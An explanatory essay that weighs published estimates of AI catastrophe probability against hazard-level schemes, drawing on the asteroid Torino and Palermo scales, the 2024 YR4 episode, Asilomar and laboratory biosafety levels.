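# Hazard levels modeled on biosafety levels as an alternative to AI catastrophe probabilities

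## Why look for an alternative to AI catastrophe probabilities?

A hazard level is one of a short, ordered list of danger categories, each tied to required precautions. Biologists have long worked in laboratories assigned to one of four biosafety levels, with higher levels requiring stricter working practices, equipment and building design. In recent years, some AI developers and governments have borrowed the scheme for AI models. They sort models by capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and attach safeguards to each category. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels are an early example. Much of the public argument about AI catastrophe, though, relies on estimates of how probable it is.

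An official who has to justify spending or rules will encounter both catastrophe probabilities and hazard levels. One adviser reports that AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction. Another reports that a new model has reached level 3, which calls for certain precautions. The official can weigh the 5% against other dangers and the cost of acting, provided somebody can explain where the number came from. The official can check the level, at least in principle, by having someone test the model, but the level doesn't indicate how likely a disaster is.

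### Hazard, likelihood and risk

Everyday speech mixes up hazard, likelihood, severity and risk. An old tree leaning over a parking space is a hazard, meaning something able to cause harm, whether or not the harm is likely. Likelihood is the probability that a stated harm happens within a stated period, such as a 1% chance that the trunk falls on a car this year. Severity is how bad the harm would be, here a wrecked car worth $20,000. Risk combines likelihood and severity. The same tree over an empty field is still a hazard, but the risk is close to zero.

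Expected harm expresses risk as a single number, the sum of each outcome's harm multiplied by its probability, usually per year. If a tree has a 1% chance each year of falling and doing $20,000 of damage, and a 4% chance of dropping a branch that does $1,000 of damage, the expected harm is 0.01 × $20,000 + 0.04 × $1,000, or $240 a year. The owner can compare that with the price of a tree surgeon.

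The international risk management standard ISO 31000 likewise advises large organizations to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood and to spend effort in proportion to expected harm, as Saeri, Graham and colleagues note in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This calculation requires a likelihood, which is why people keep trying to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe.

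### How far apart the estimates are

The most quoted figure comes from a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in the fall of 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, about 15% of those contacted. Each respondent randomly received one of three questions about extinction. The basic question was how likely advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second was how likely human inability to control advanced AI systems was to cause this, and the third was the basic question with a limit of 100 years.

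A year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had run a more elaborate exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 forecasters debated in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their forecasts. They included specialists in fields such as AI and "superforecasters", generalists with good records on short-range questions, mostly in geopolitics and economics. Rose Hadshar and the institute wrote up the AI results. The tournament asked separate questions about extinction and catastrophe, which it defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period.

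The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel, and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's answers from May and June 2026. The question on catastrophe used the same one-tenth threshold, but the forecasters answered it separately for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030.

| Source | Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
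| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 661 AI researchers | The same, through inability to control AI | 10% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 655 AI researchers | The same as the first, within 100 years | 5% |
| Hadshar, 2022 | 29 AI specialists | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Hadshar, 2022 | 88 superforecasters | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Hadshar, 2022 | AI specialists | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 12% |
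| Hadshar, 2022 | Superforecasters | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Experts | AI catastrophe by 2100, slow progress | 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Experts | AI catastrophe by 2100, rapid progress | 10% |

In the first two rows, the median probability of extinction from losing control of AI is twice the median for extinction from AI in general. It should not be higher, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction. Respondents were randomly assigned to the questions, so the wording is the most likely explanation. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and cite a much larger effect in a related study, where college graduates gave answers nearly a millionfold apart depending on how researchers phrased the question.

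Headline numbers also depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard whose median answer to an adapted version of the basic AI Impacts question fell in the 40–60% band. The gap between this audience and the researchers surveyed in 2023 is not very surprising, since the audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject and answered after two more years of AI progress.

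AI models agree with one another far more than human experts do. For the 2026 paper *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, researchers asked 241 models the survey question. The title states the finding, and nine tenths of the estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. However, the models learned from much the same human writing, so their estimates are not independent.

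Discussion has not brought the human forecasters into agreement either. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of debate, with incentives to share their best arguments, neither the specialists nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other group's views. In a 2023 follow-up, the organizers had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not work through their disagreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the worried group put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the other group put it at 0.12%, a ratio of more than 160.

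Experts and superforecasters disagree mostly about the most extreme outcomes. On the 2026 panel, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

Saeri and colleagues got much higher probabilities over a much shorter period. In their Delphi study, experts answered anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then revised their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of its 272 participants completed all three. Participants rated only those of the 24 AI risks in which they claimed expertise, spreading 100 percentage points for each risk over five grades of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something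 intangible such as democratic norms. Assuming nobody adds new precautions, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030. The highest figure was 21.5%, for dangerous AI capabilities. When the experts assumed cost-effective precautions, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed at 5% or more.

A million deaths is a far lower threshold than the tournament's tenth of humanity, roughly 800 million people, so its probability should be higher. Saeri and colleagues also warn that their figures are average beliefs, not calibrated frequencies, that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across the 10% line, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the public summary of the study, includes less of this caution. One heading states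 that 18 risk domains "carry ≥10% probability of catastrophic outcomes", and the summary adds that most established risk management frameworks would class such a probability as intolerable and require action.

So the policy can depend on which estimate is used. Saeri and colleagues put the comparable forecasts from earlier tournaments at between 0.01% and 0.35% for a catastrophe by 2030. If the catastrophe would kill 800 million people, the expected number of deaths is 80,000 at the bottom of that range and 2.8 million at the top. An official could use those two figures to defend very different budgets, and the tournament data don't show which is more accurate.

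### Why a guess may not justify a rule

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see a spread like this as a sign of guessing. They object to governments using such forecasts, but not to academics forecasting extinction or companies using the forecasts privately. A government that limits people's freedom owes them a reason they can examine, and an official relying on a forecast can only pass on the forecaster's explanation. If a government cites a 5% risk estimate when it forbids a company to release a model for public download, the company can fairly ask how the forecaster arrived at that number.

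An insurer can justify a driver's premium with the accident records of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgment, but for car accidents the choice might shift the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. To estimate the probability of extinction by AI, forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these bears on the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it.

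A good enough theory can substitute for past cases. Nobody has watched an asteroid wipe out a civilization, but astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts, know how frequency falls as energy rises, and can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them work out how much dust would darken the sky and ruin harvests. The Torino scale for asteroid danger can therefore include a calculated probability. There is no comparable theory for AI. The nearest attempts start from the number of computations in a human brain and assume that a machine would need about as many. That assumption is much shakier than anything in orbital mechanics, and these attempts don't address loss of control in any case.

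That leaves personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor read the tournament forecasters' written reasons and found ordinary speculation with no quantitative models behind it. People often trust a forecaster who has a good record but no model, but a record on elections or wars may not carry over to extinction, which is rare enough that a bad forecaster could go undetected.

Their thought experiment on the second point compares two forecasters. One knows the true probability of every event. The other does too, but never reports a probability below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. If the two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would do better under the logarithmic score, a standard measure based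 on the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it would take around a trillion.

Those totals depend heavily on the assumption that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out. The better forecaster's average advantage under the logarithmic score is then about 0.000025 per question, with a standard deviation of about 0.005, so roughly a hundred thousand questions would be enough to tell the two apart. That is a thousand times fewer than the published figure, but the practical conclusion still holds because the whole 2022 tournament had only 172 questions.

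Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the guesses run high, because people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and worry about extinction may draw people into forecasting. The survey data are slight evidence against this. Katja Grace reports in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) that respondents who had hardly ever thought about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same 5% median as everyone else, so committed worriers did not produce that figure. The whole field may still overestimate its own importance, which no survey of the field can rule out.

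### The case for saying the number anyway

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus and before that at the Forecasting Research Institute, replied that officials lose more than they gain by giving up probabilities. Everyone who argues about policy makes claims about the future, including Narayanan and Kapoor, who write that restricting AI development is likely to increase the danger but don't say by how much. Without a number, "likely" and "negligible" mean different things to different readers, and nobody can later hold the writer to them.

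In Hickman's example, one person puts the risk from AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. An AI-assisted cyberattack then shuts down the American power grid for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises the estimate to one in a thousand. The second, who had expected the attack, raises it only to 10.2%. The size of each revision shows what each person had believed about the world. The first person's numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of an attack that would raise the risk to one in a thousand implies an initial risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. This error somewhat supports Hickman's case, since no one could have caught it if the person had only said "very unlikely".

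The argument that stating probabilities makes forecasters accountable is harder to defend. Hickman cites a Metaculus question on whether Russia would invade Ukraine. The crowd's forecast rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on February 11, 2022, while newspapers were still printing confident denials, and Russia invaded on February 24. Extinction forecasts can't be checked against the outcome in this way, so Hickman proposes judging people by their shorter-range forecasts about AI and trusting those who are consistently right.

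The Forecasting Research Institute has since tried this in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which covers the 38 tournament questions with known answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of that happening by then, while specialists had given 8.6%. The specialists, who were more worried about AI, came closer on that question, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. Individual accuracy also had no detectable correlation with views on long-range risk, so an official could not use the forecasters' records to choose between the 3% and 0.38% estimates.

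Hickman argues more convincingly that the exact probability matters less than the search for precursors, the events and scenarios that should worry a government before any catastrophe. Grace makes a related point about the survey, which is that policy already depends on guesses about the future, and the stated guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. Both points are good reasons to listen to forecasters, but neither gives the official an answer when the company asks why the probability is 5% and not 0.05%.

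### What hazard levels promise

Narayanan and Kapoor end by calling for policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Hazard levels are an attempt at roughly that kind of policy, although Narayanan and Kapoor do not propose them and oppose restrictions on AI development.

A town can manage its trees this way by requiring a yearly inspection of every tree tall enough to hit a road. The council does not have to calculate the chance that any particular tree will fall. Two members who disagree about that chance by a factor of a hundred can both vote for the rule, as long as they agree on how tall the tree is and that an inspection is sensible.

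The hope for AI hazard levels is that someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and someone who puts it at 0.12% could agree that a model able to guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen needs stronger protection than one that cannot. Testers can start investigating whether an existing model has this ability now, without waiting until 2100. The official would then have to defend in public the claims that the model has the ability and that the precautions are appropriate for it.

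## What gave the asteroid scales their credibility?

Astronomers have published danger levels for asteroids since 1999. Their Torino scale gives each possible collision with Earth in the next 100 years a whole number from 0 to 10. Unlike an AI hazard level, the number depends on likelihood as well as severity. In early 2025 the asteroid 2024 YR4 reached level 3, and NASA later published a chronology of who calculated what and whom they told.

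### How an asteroid gets its number

Richard Binzel, an astronomer at MIT, presented a first version of the scale at a United Nations conference in 1995. It did not catch on, according to The Planetary Society's *Astronomers Revise Torino Scale Asteroid Advisory System*. Binzel brought a reworked version to a workshop in Turin (Torino in Italian) in 1999, and the International Astronomical Union adopted it that year.

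Astronomers place an asteroid on the scale using the energy it would release on impact and the probability that it will hit Earth on a given date. The energy is half the asteroid's mass multiplied by the square of its speed. Astronomers can calculate the speed precisely from the orbit, but they usually have to estimate the mass from the asteroid's brightness. *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts* (Chesley, Chodas and colleagues, 2002) describes this estimate as accurate to within a factor of about two in most cases. Binzel divided a chart of energy against probability into numbered regions, and an asteroid's level is the number of the region it falls in. NASA currently describes the levels roughly as follows.

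| Level | Heading | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No hazard | Practically no chance of a collision, or an object too small to do much damage |
| 1 | Normal | A collision is extremely unlikely |
| 2 | Meriting attention by astronomers | A somewhat close pass, with a collision very unlikely |
| 3 and 4 | Meriting attention by astronomers | At least a 1% chance of local (3) or regional (4) destruction |
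| 5 to 7 | Threatening | A serious but uncertain threat of regional (5) or global (6 and 7) catastrophe |
| 8 to 10 | Certain collisions | A certain collision with local (8), regional (9) or global (10) effects |

The headings for levels 2 to 4 originally included the phrase "meriting concern", and critics complained that the scale was frightening people, the opposite of what Binzel wanted. After nearly a year of consultation, Binzel and other astronomers published calmer wording in the fall of 2004. The calculations did not change, according to MIT News' *Revised asteroid scale aids understanding of impact risk*. The main additions were advice on who should pay attention and a reminder that further observations will most likely bring the level down to 0. The revision did not satisfy the critics cited in *Asteroid Threat Scale Revised* who thought asteroid risks were too complex to reduce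 to numbers and colors at all.

*2024 YR4* (2026), a paper on the search for old images of that asteroid, calls the scale "semi-arbitrary", which seems fair, since nothing in physics puts a boundary at a 1% chance. The level also doesn't depend on the time until impact, so an impact in 90 days gets the same number as an otherwise identical one in 90 years. NASA partly makes up for this by stating that levels 3 and 4 merit officials' attention if the encounter is less than a decade away.

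### The Palermo scale

Chesley and colleagues wanted something finer for specialists, who have to decide which of many possible impacts deserve telescope time. Their Palermo scale compares the probability of one particular impact with the probability that some other object of at least the same energy will hit Earth first:

Palermo score = log₁₀ [ P ÷ (f × T) ]

P is the probability of the impact and T is the number of years until it would happen. The background frequency, f, is the yearly rate of impacts with at least the same energy. It is f = 0.03 × E^(−4/5), where E is the energy in megatons of TNT. A score of 0 means the asteroid is as threatening as the background over those T years. A score of +1 means it is ten times as threatening, and −2 means a hundredth.

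NASA's estimate of the probability that 2024 YR4 would hit Earth on December 22, 2032 peaked at 3.1% on February 18, 2025, 7.84 years before the possible impact. Astronomy's *Asteroid 2024 YR4's odds of hitting Earth in 2032* gives the energy as 7.7 megatons. The background frequency for that energy is 0.03 × 7.7^(−4/5), or about 0.0059 impacts a year (one every 170 years), which comes to 0.046 over 7.84 years. Dividing 0.031 by 0.046 gives 0.67, so the risk from the asteroid at its peak was about two thirds of the background risk. The logarithm of 0.67 is −0.17. The European Space Agency (ESA) put the peak probability at 2.8%, which gives −0.22 with the same energy, close to the −0.20 that ESA published.

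ESA's *Newsletter March 2025* (2025) lists the highest scores since astronomers introduced the scale. These four are at the top.

| Asteroid | Year of possible impact | Highest Palermo score | Torino level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apophis | 2029 | +1.07 | 4 |
| 2002 NT7 | 2019 | +0.18 | 1 |
| 1950 DA | 2880 | +0.17 | None, as the date is over 100 years away |
| 2024 YR4 | 2032 | −0.20 | 3 |

The two scales do not always agree on which asteroid is more hazardous. 2002 NT7 scored higher than 2024 YR4 on the Palermo scale but lower on the Torino scale, where it reached only level 1. It was much larger but had a much smaller chance of hitting, and the Torino boundaries give less weight to very large impacts, as Chesley and colleagues point out.

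Estimates of the background frequency also vary widely. Farnocchia (2025), in *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*, a set of slides from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, gives an average of about 5,000 years between impacts of this size, roughly thirty times the interval in the Palermo formula. ESA's newsletter gives an interval of a few centuries. With Farnocchia's figure, 2024 YR4 would have scored about +1.3 on the Palermo scale, which means a risk twenty times the background. Griffin's press article, *Why we should get used to being worried about asteroids*, told readers that Earth was at more risk from some unknown object than from 2024 YR4, which is true at the formula's rate but not at Farnocchia's. Using one fixed formula lets astronomers compare asteroids consistently, but whether this reassurance is correct depends on the true background rate.

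### Apophis and 2024 YR4

The highest Torino level so far is 4, which Apophis reached in December 2004. Astronomers estimated that the asteroid, which is more than 300 meters across, had up to a 2.7% chance of hitting Earth on April 13, 2029. The alert lasted only a few days. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) describes how astronomers found Apophis in archived images taken three months before its discovery. Those images extended its observed track enough to rule out the 2029 impact.

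A survey telescope in Chile spotted the asteroid 2024 YR4 on December 27, 2024, two days after it had passed Earth. NASA, ESA and an Italian center called NEODyS each run software that checks new asteroids for possible impacts. All three put the probability of an impact in 2032 at around 0.05%, and their figures differed by less than 20%. But the figures fell on either side of the boundary between levels 0 and 1 on the Torino scale, so the two European centers assigned level 1 while NASA assigned level 0. NASA moved to level 1 on December 29, after more observations.

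The probability then rose for seven weeks, as it usually does for a while when an asteroid is going to pass close to Earth. Astronomers can only narrow the asteroid's position on the date of the possible impact to a long, thin region of space. If the region is 100 times as long as the Earth is wide and every position in it is equally likely, the chance of a hit is about 1%. Better observations might shrink the region to 32 Earth widths. If the Earth is still inside, the chance rises to about 3%, although nothing about the asteroid has changed. If the region shrinks again, the Earth will probably fall outside it, and the chance will drop to almost zero.

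Farnocchia simulated this process as it happened. In mid-January the simulations gave a 70% chance that the probability would pass 1%, which it did on January 27, raising the asteroid to level 3. On February 4, Farnocchia expected the probability to drop below 0.1% eventually, but in the worst simulated case it went above 20%. It peaked on February 18, at 3.1% according to NASA, 2.8% according to ESA and 2.3% according to NEODyS. NASA's figure fell to 1.5% the next day and 0.28% the day after, as BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *Chance of asteroid hitting Earth is practically zero* (2025) reports. By February 24 it was 0.004%, and the asteroid was back at level 0.

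### What triggered the official warnings

Two UN-endorsed international bodies deal with asteroid threats. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) brings together observers and modelers and issues warnings. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group is a forum where space agencies discuss whether to send a spacecraft. On January 29, 2025, IAWN formally notified the planning group and the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs about asteroid 2024 YR4, the first such notification outside an exercise. The UN office forwarded the notification to member states the next day.

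This notification, IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), gives as its reason IAWN's duty to warn of any object larger than about 10 meters with more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth. It does not mention the Torino scale. Universe Today's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Was Earth's First Real-Life Defense Test* instead credits the level 3 rating with causing the notification. The confusion is understandable, because level 3 also starts at 1% and the asteroid met both conditions at once.

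The IAWN warning rule and the Torino scale can give different results for a smaller asteroid. The object that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 was about 20 meters across and released about half a megaton of energy. It damaged more than 7,200 buildings and injured over 1,500 people. If astronomers found another one that size with a 50% chance of impact, IAWN would have to issue a warning, but the Torino level would be 0 because the energy is below 1 megaton.

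The warning inside the American government also went out at an impact probability of 1%. On the evening of January 28, NASA's planetary defense office began notifying other agencies, including the federal emergency agency, the State Department and the White House science office. It did so under a standing NASA directive, according to *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for the office.

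The planning group's guidelines suggest considering a spacecraft mission for an asteroid larger than 50 meters with more than a 1% chance of hitting within 50 years. 2024 YR4 probably qualified under the estimates at the time, but the group judged it premature to recommend a mission because telescopes could follow the asteroid until April and waiting a few weeks would do little harm. IAWN (2025) had already said it would issue another notice if the impact probability rose above 10% (the agreed threshold for planning on the ground), fell below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid faded from view. The probability fell below 1%, and IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) gave the all-clear on February 24.

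The two scales were useful earlier in the process. A Palermo score above −2 made the three centers check one another's work before they published anything, and the first estimate for 2024 YR4 would have scored just over that, at about −1.97. NASA's orbit specialists alerted the planetary defense office on December 31 because the Torino level had stayed at 1. Borzych reports that this was too late to use the Goldstone radar in California, which could have pinned down the orbit; the last chance was around December 29. Level 1 comes with the advice that the public has no cause for concern. That is sensible advice for the public, but it doesn't help a radar operator who has two days to act. NASA has since experimented with automatic alerts at level 1.

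### Did the scale win official attention?

The U.S. Congress took asteroids seriously before the scales existed. It asked NASA to study the impact hazard in 1991, according to NASA's obituary of George Brown, the congressman who pressed for it, and the resulting Spaceguard report came out in 1992. The U.S. response is therefore not a precedent for AI hazard levels, since it doesn't show that a simple scale can persuade a government to take a risk seriously.

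In July 1994, astronomers watched fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter. The following month, NASA set up a committee to plan a ten-year search for asteroids and comets more than a kilometer across, because a House committee had demanded a plan by February 1995. NASA opened a program office for the work in 1998. Its goal was to find 90% of these objects by 2008, according to the House Committee on Science's *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids* (2003).

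Binzel's first version therefore appeared a year after the comet and four years after Congress's first request. NASA's program office was already running when the astronomers adopted the final version. The scale may have helped keep officials interested afterward, but the House committee attributed the public interest in 2002 partly to several recent close approaches. The comet is a more likely cause of officials' interest, though it also came too late to explain the 1991 request.

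More plausibly, the scale made it easier to publish alarming calculations. As searches improved, astronomers argued about whether to keep possible collisions secret, and the working group responsible for the scale firmly favored openness. Astronomers then needed a way to tell the public, without causing a panic, about an asteroid with a 1-in-5,000 chance of hitting. In 2025 NASA and ESA posted each new probability for 2024 YR4 on public websites, next to a hazard level whose official description said the level would most likely drop to 0.

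Some newspapers called the asteroid a "city killer" anyway. One redrew the map of possible impact sites to include several extra countries, and smaller papers copied it. Borzych found most of the coverage factual, but that finding comes from NASA's review of its own performance. NASA and ESA had also coordinated their press statements closely, so it is hard to know how much the Torino number contributed. Binzel told Griffin that honesty means accepting public annoyance over false alarms.

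### Why the numbers were defensible

Astronomers calculated the 3.1% impact probability in February 2025 from telescope observations and the equations of motion, using a program that finds the possible orbits that end in a collision. Another astronomer could have repeated the calculation, which nobody can do with the AI forecasts.

Chesley and colleagues warned in 2002 that computed impact probabilities could be off by a factor of ten or more, although the error was generally much smaller. On January 21, 2025, NASA's estimate for 2024 YR4 was about 0.5%, while ESA's was 0.99% and NEODyS's was 0.89%. These estimates differed by a factor of about two, far less than those of AI forecasters. The astronomers could also trace their disagreement to specific choices, such as giving more weight to particular observations or treating timing errors and outliers differently.

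The three centers' agreement is a little less impressive because they held technical meetings on January 22 and 23 to compare results. According to Farnocchia's slides, they agreed that minor differences were acceptable but that "1% should be crossed at the same time". All three crossed it on January 27. An official who took this as three separate confirmations would have been overconfident, since the centers had just compared results and were using the same observations. But they kept their own methods, and their different peaks in February suggest that none was simply copying the others. Japan's space agency used its own software and got similar, slightly lower results.

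Officials could compare the probability with the background rate, although that rate is uncertain. Farnocchia pointed out that if an asteroid of this size hits every 5,000 years, one with a 1% chance of hitting should turn up about every 50 years, because there should be a hundred such alarms for each real impact. This comparison can help a minister decide how worried to be. It is also a rough test of the astronomers' estimates, since 1% alarms every month would suggest that their probabilities were too high.

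When the planning group decided to wait, it also expected that telescopes would soon settle the question or at least narrow the uncertainty. A later asteroid, 2025 FA22, reached level 1 in April 2025 with about a 1 in 8,300 chance of impact and was back at level 0 within days. The remaining chance that 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon rose to 4.3% by June 2025, but IAWN's *2024 YR4* (2026) reports that new observations from the James Webb Space Telescope eliminated it. Asteroid levels fall because better measurements rule out possible orbits, but an AI model's level may have no equivalent way to fall.

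### Two attempts at a Torino scale for AI

Tommaso Dorigo, a particle physicist, proposed a Torino scale for AI on the website Science 2.0 after the release of ChatGPT. Dorigo listed seven threats, from stock market disruption to a superintelligence with goals of its own, and rated the likelihood of each over several time spans and its severity on a three-grade scale. The likelihood bands run from below 1 in 10,000 to above 50%. The two ratings combine into a threat index that goes up to 10.

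Dorigo's index gives any existential threat a 10 if its probability is above 1 in 10,000 and a 9 if it is below. Forecasters who put the risk from AI at 20% and at 0.12% would both give it a 10, and someone who put it at one in a billion would still have to give it a 9. On the Torino scale, by contrast, a 10 means a collision is certain. Dorigo's index avoids the dispute over probabilities because they barely affect the score, but for the same reason it can't help an official choose between a large budget and a small one.

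Dorigo acknowledges that the likelihoods are "totally arbitrary" and the severities very debatable, so the values should not guide decisions such as how to allocate resources. The exercise was meant to start a structured discussion, and it is reasonable enough for that purpose.

In *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale, similar to Torino scale*, Turchin and Denkenberger proposed a scale of six colors, from white to purple, meant to cover all kinds of global catastrophe, including those whose probability is unknown. If the probability of a catastrophe over the next 100 years is known, it determines the color. For AI, where it isn't known, the color depends on how much preventive action the danger requires. They rated AI red, full-scale nuclear war and synthetic biology orange, natural pandemics and supervolcanoes yellow, and asteroids green.

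They defend the second rule by arguing that for many existential risks, the right amount of prevention hardly depends on the exact probability. The reasoning behind the town's tree inspections was similar, but the council could measure the trees. Turchin and Denkenberger would have a group of experts gather the available information and announce a color, with no measurement that an outsider could repeat. The red rating wouldn't help an official explain why AI needs more prevention than supervolcanoes, because the experts would have chosen red by deciding how much prevention AI needs.

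## What do biosafety levels measure?

A biosafety level describes the precautions a laboratory takes, not how dangerous its microbes are or how likely they are to escape. The levels date from the 1970s, when biologists needed rules for experiments whose dangers nobody could calculate. Anthropic borrowed the scheme for AI models in 2023.

### Asilomar and the first guidelines

In the early 1970s, biochemists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms, and to copy it in bacteria. Some worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumor virus might escape and infect people. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* points out that many of those doing the work had less experience than microbiologists in managing biological risks. In 1974, leading researchers asked their colleagues to hold off on certain experiments until a conference could assess the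 dangers.

The conference met at Asilomar, California, from February 24 to 27, 1975. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) notes that individual scientists, not governments, organized it. The participants adopted the principles that researchers should consider containment when they design an experiment and that the effectiveness of the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible.

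The participants had very little to base an estimate on. Philippe Kourilsky, a participant quoted in *Trust in Science*, said the analysis of benefits and hazards was locked in "concentric circles of ignorance", since researchers could only learn how dangerous the experiments were by doing some of them. According to *Exploring the Impact of Tensions in Stakeholder Norms*, the participants accepted that the first estimates would be intuitive and that later knowledge would improve them.

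The meeting's participants sorted experiments by how dangerous they seemed and defined four matching levels of physical containment. *CRISPR as agent* calls these four levels the meeting's most significant outcome. The participants also recommended biological containment, using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They only had to agree that genes from a tumor virus called for more care than genes from a fruit fly, without estimating whether an experiment had a 1% or a 0.001% chance of starting an outbreak.

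The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in June 1976 that drew largely on the Asilomar discussions. Laboratories had to follow them to receive NIH funding. *Asilomar Goes Underground* describes how the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, still considered rules of its own because it saw the laboratories as a public health matter for their neighbors.

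The original rankings turned out to be too cautious. Researchers tested some of the feared scenarios and found that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumor virus were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. Laboratory workers did not fall ill from recombinant DNA. NIH relaxed the guidelines in steps starting in 1979, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most of the experiments or moved them to lower containment.

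The precautions for recombinant DNA took years to relax because experts had to change their minds about the hazard itself, whereas an asteroid's Torino level can fall within days. The experts had good evidence about common experiments but less about unusual ones, and a few years without an accident can't rule out a rare disaster.

### Risk groups and biosafety levels

The main American biosafety manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (BMBL), dates from 1984 and is a joint publication of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and NIH. *BMBL 6th Edition* states in its foreword that it is advisory, although some people use it as a regulation, and that no single document could cover every possible combination of risks and precautions.

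Biologists use two four-step scales that are easy to confuse. Risk groups classify biological agents, such as viruses and bacteria, by their danger to people and the community, while biosafety levels classify laboratories.

| Number | Risk group (the agent) | Biosafety level (the laboratory) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not known to cause disease in healthy adults | Basic good practice and a sink for washing hands |
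| 2 | Causes disease that is rarely serious and often preventable or treatable | Restricted access, and cabinets that contain splashes and airborne droplets |
| 3 | Causes serious or lethal disease that may be preventable or treatable | Air flowing inward, and entry through two sets of self-closing doors |
| 4 | Causes serious or lethal disease, usually with no prevention or treatment | An isolated zone or separate building, with sealed cabinets or full-body suits |

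Stony Brook University's *Biosafety Risk Assessment / Risk Groups* lists the main considerations in assigning an agent to a risk group, which are whether the agent can infect a host, how severe the disease is, and whether prevention and treatment exist. The chance of a laboratory accident isn't among them. A Risk Group 2 agent usually belongs in a biosafety level 2 (BSL-2) laboratory, but the university warns that risk groups and biosafety levels are not equivalent and that researchers can safely handle some Risk Group 3 agents at BSL-2.

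HIV is one of these. NIH puts it in Risk Group 3 because it causes a disease that is lethal if untreated and has no vaccine. But the University of Maryland's *HIV FactSheet* (2021) recommends only BSL-2 for work with patients' blood, body fluids and tissues, so a hospital doesn't need a BSL-3 laboratory to test blood for HIV. Growing the virus in research quantities calls for BSL-3 practices in a BSL-2 room, and large volumes call for a full BSL-3 laboratory.

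The virus, and therefore the hazard, is the same in all three cases, but the likelihood that someone becomes infected differs. A blood sample contains relatively little virus, and HIV doesn't normally spread through the air, so the main danger is a cut or a needle injury. A worker handling a large, concentrated batch could be exposed to far more virus through a single mistake. *Agent Summary Statements*, from an earlier edition of the American manual, treats hantaviruses similarly. It recommends BSL-2 for handling patients' serum and adds BSL-3 practices for tissue samples that may be infected.

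Laboratories judge the likelihood of an incident in a local risk assessment. The head of the laboratory, usually with the institution's biosafety committee, considers the agent, the planned work, the people doing it and the building. CDC's *Semi Quantitative Risk Characterization Tool user guide* (2026), the agency's latest aid for these assessments, separates the likelihood of an incident from its severity.

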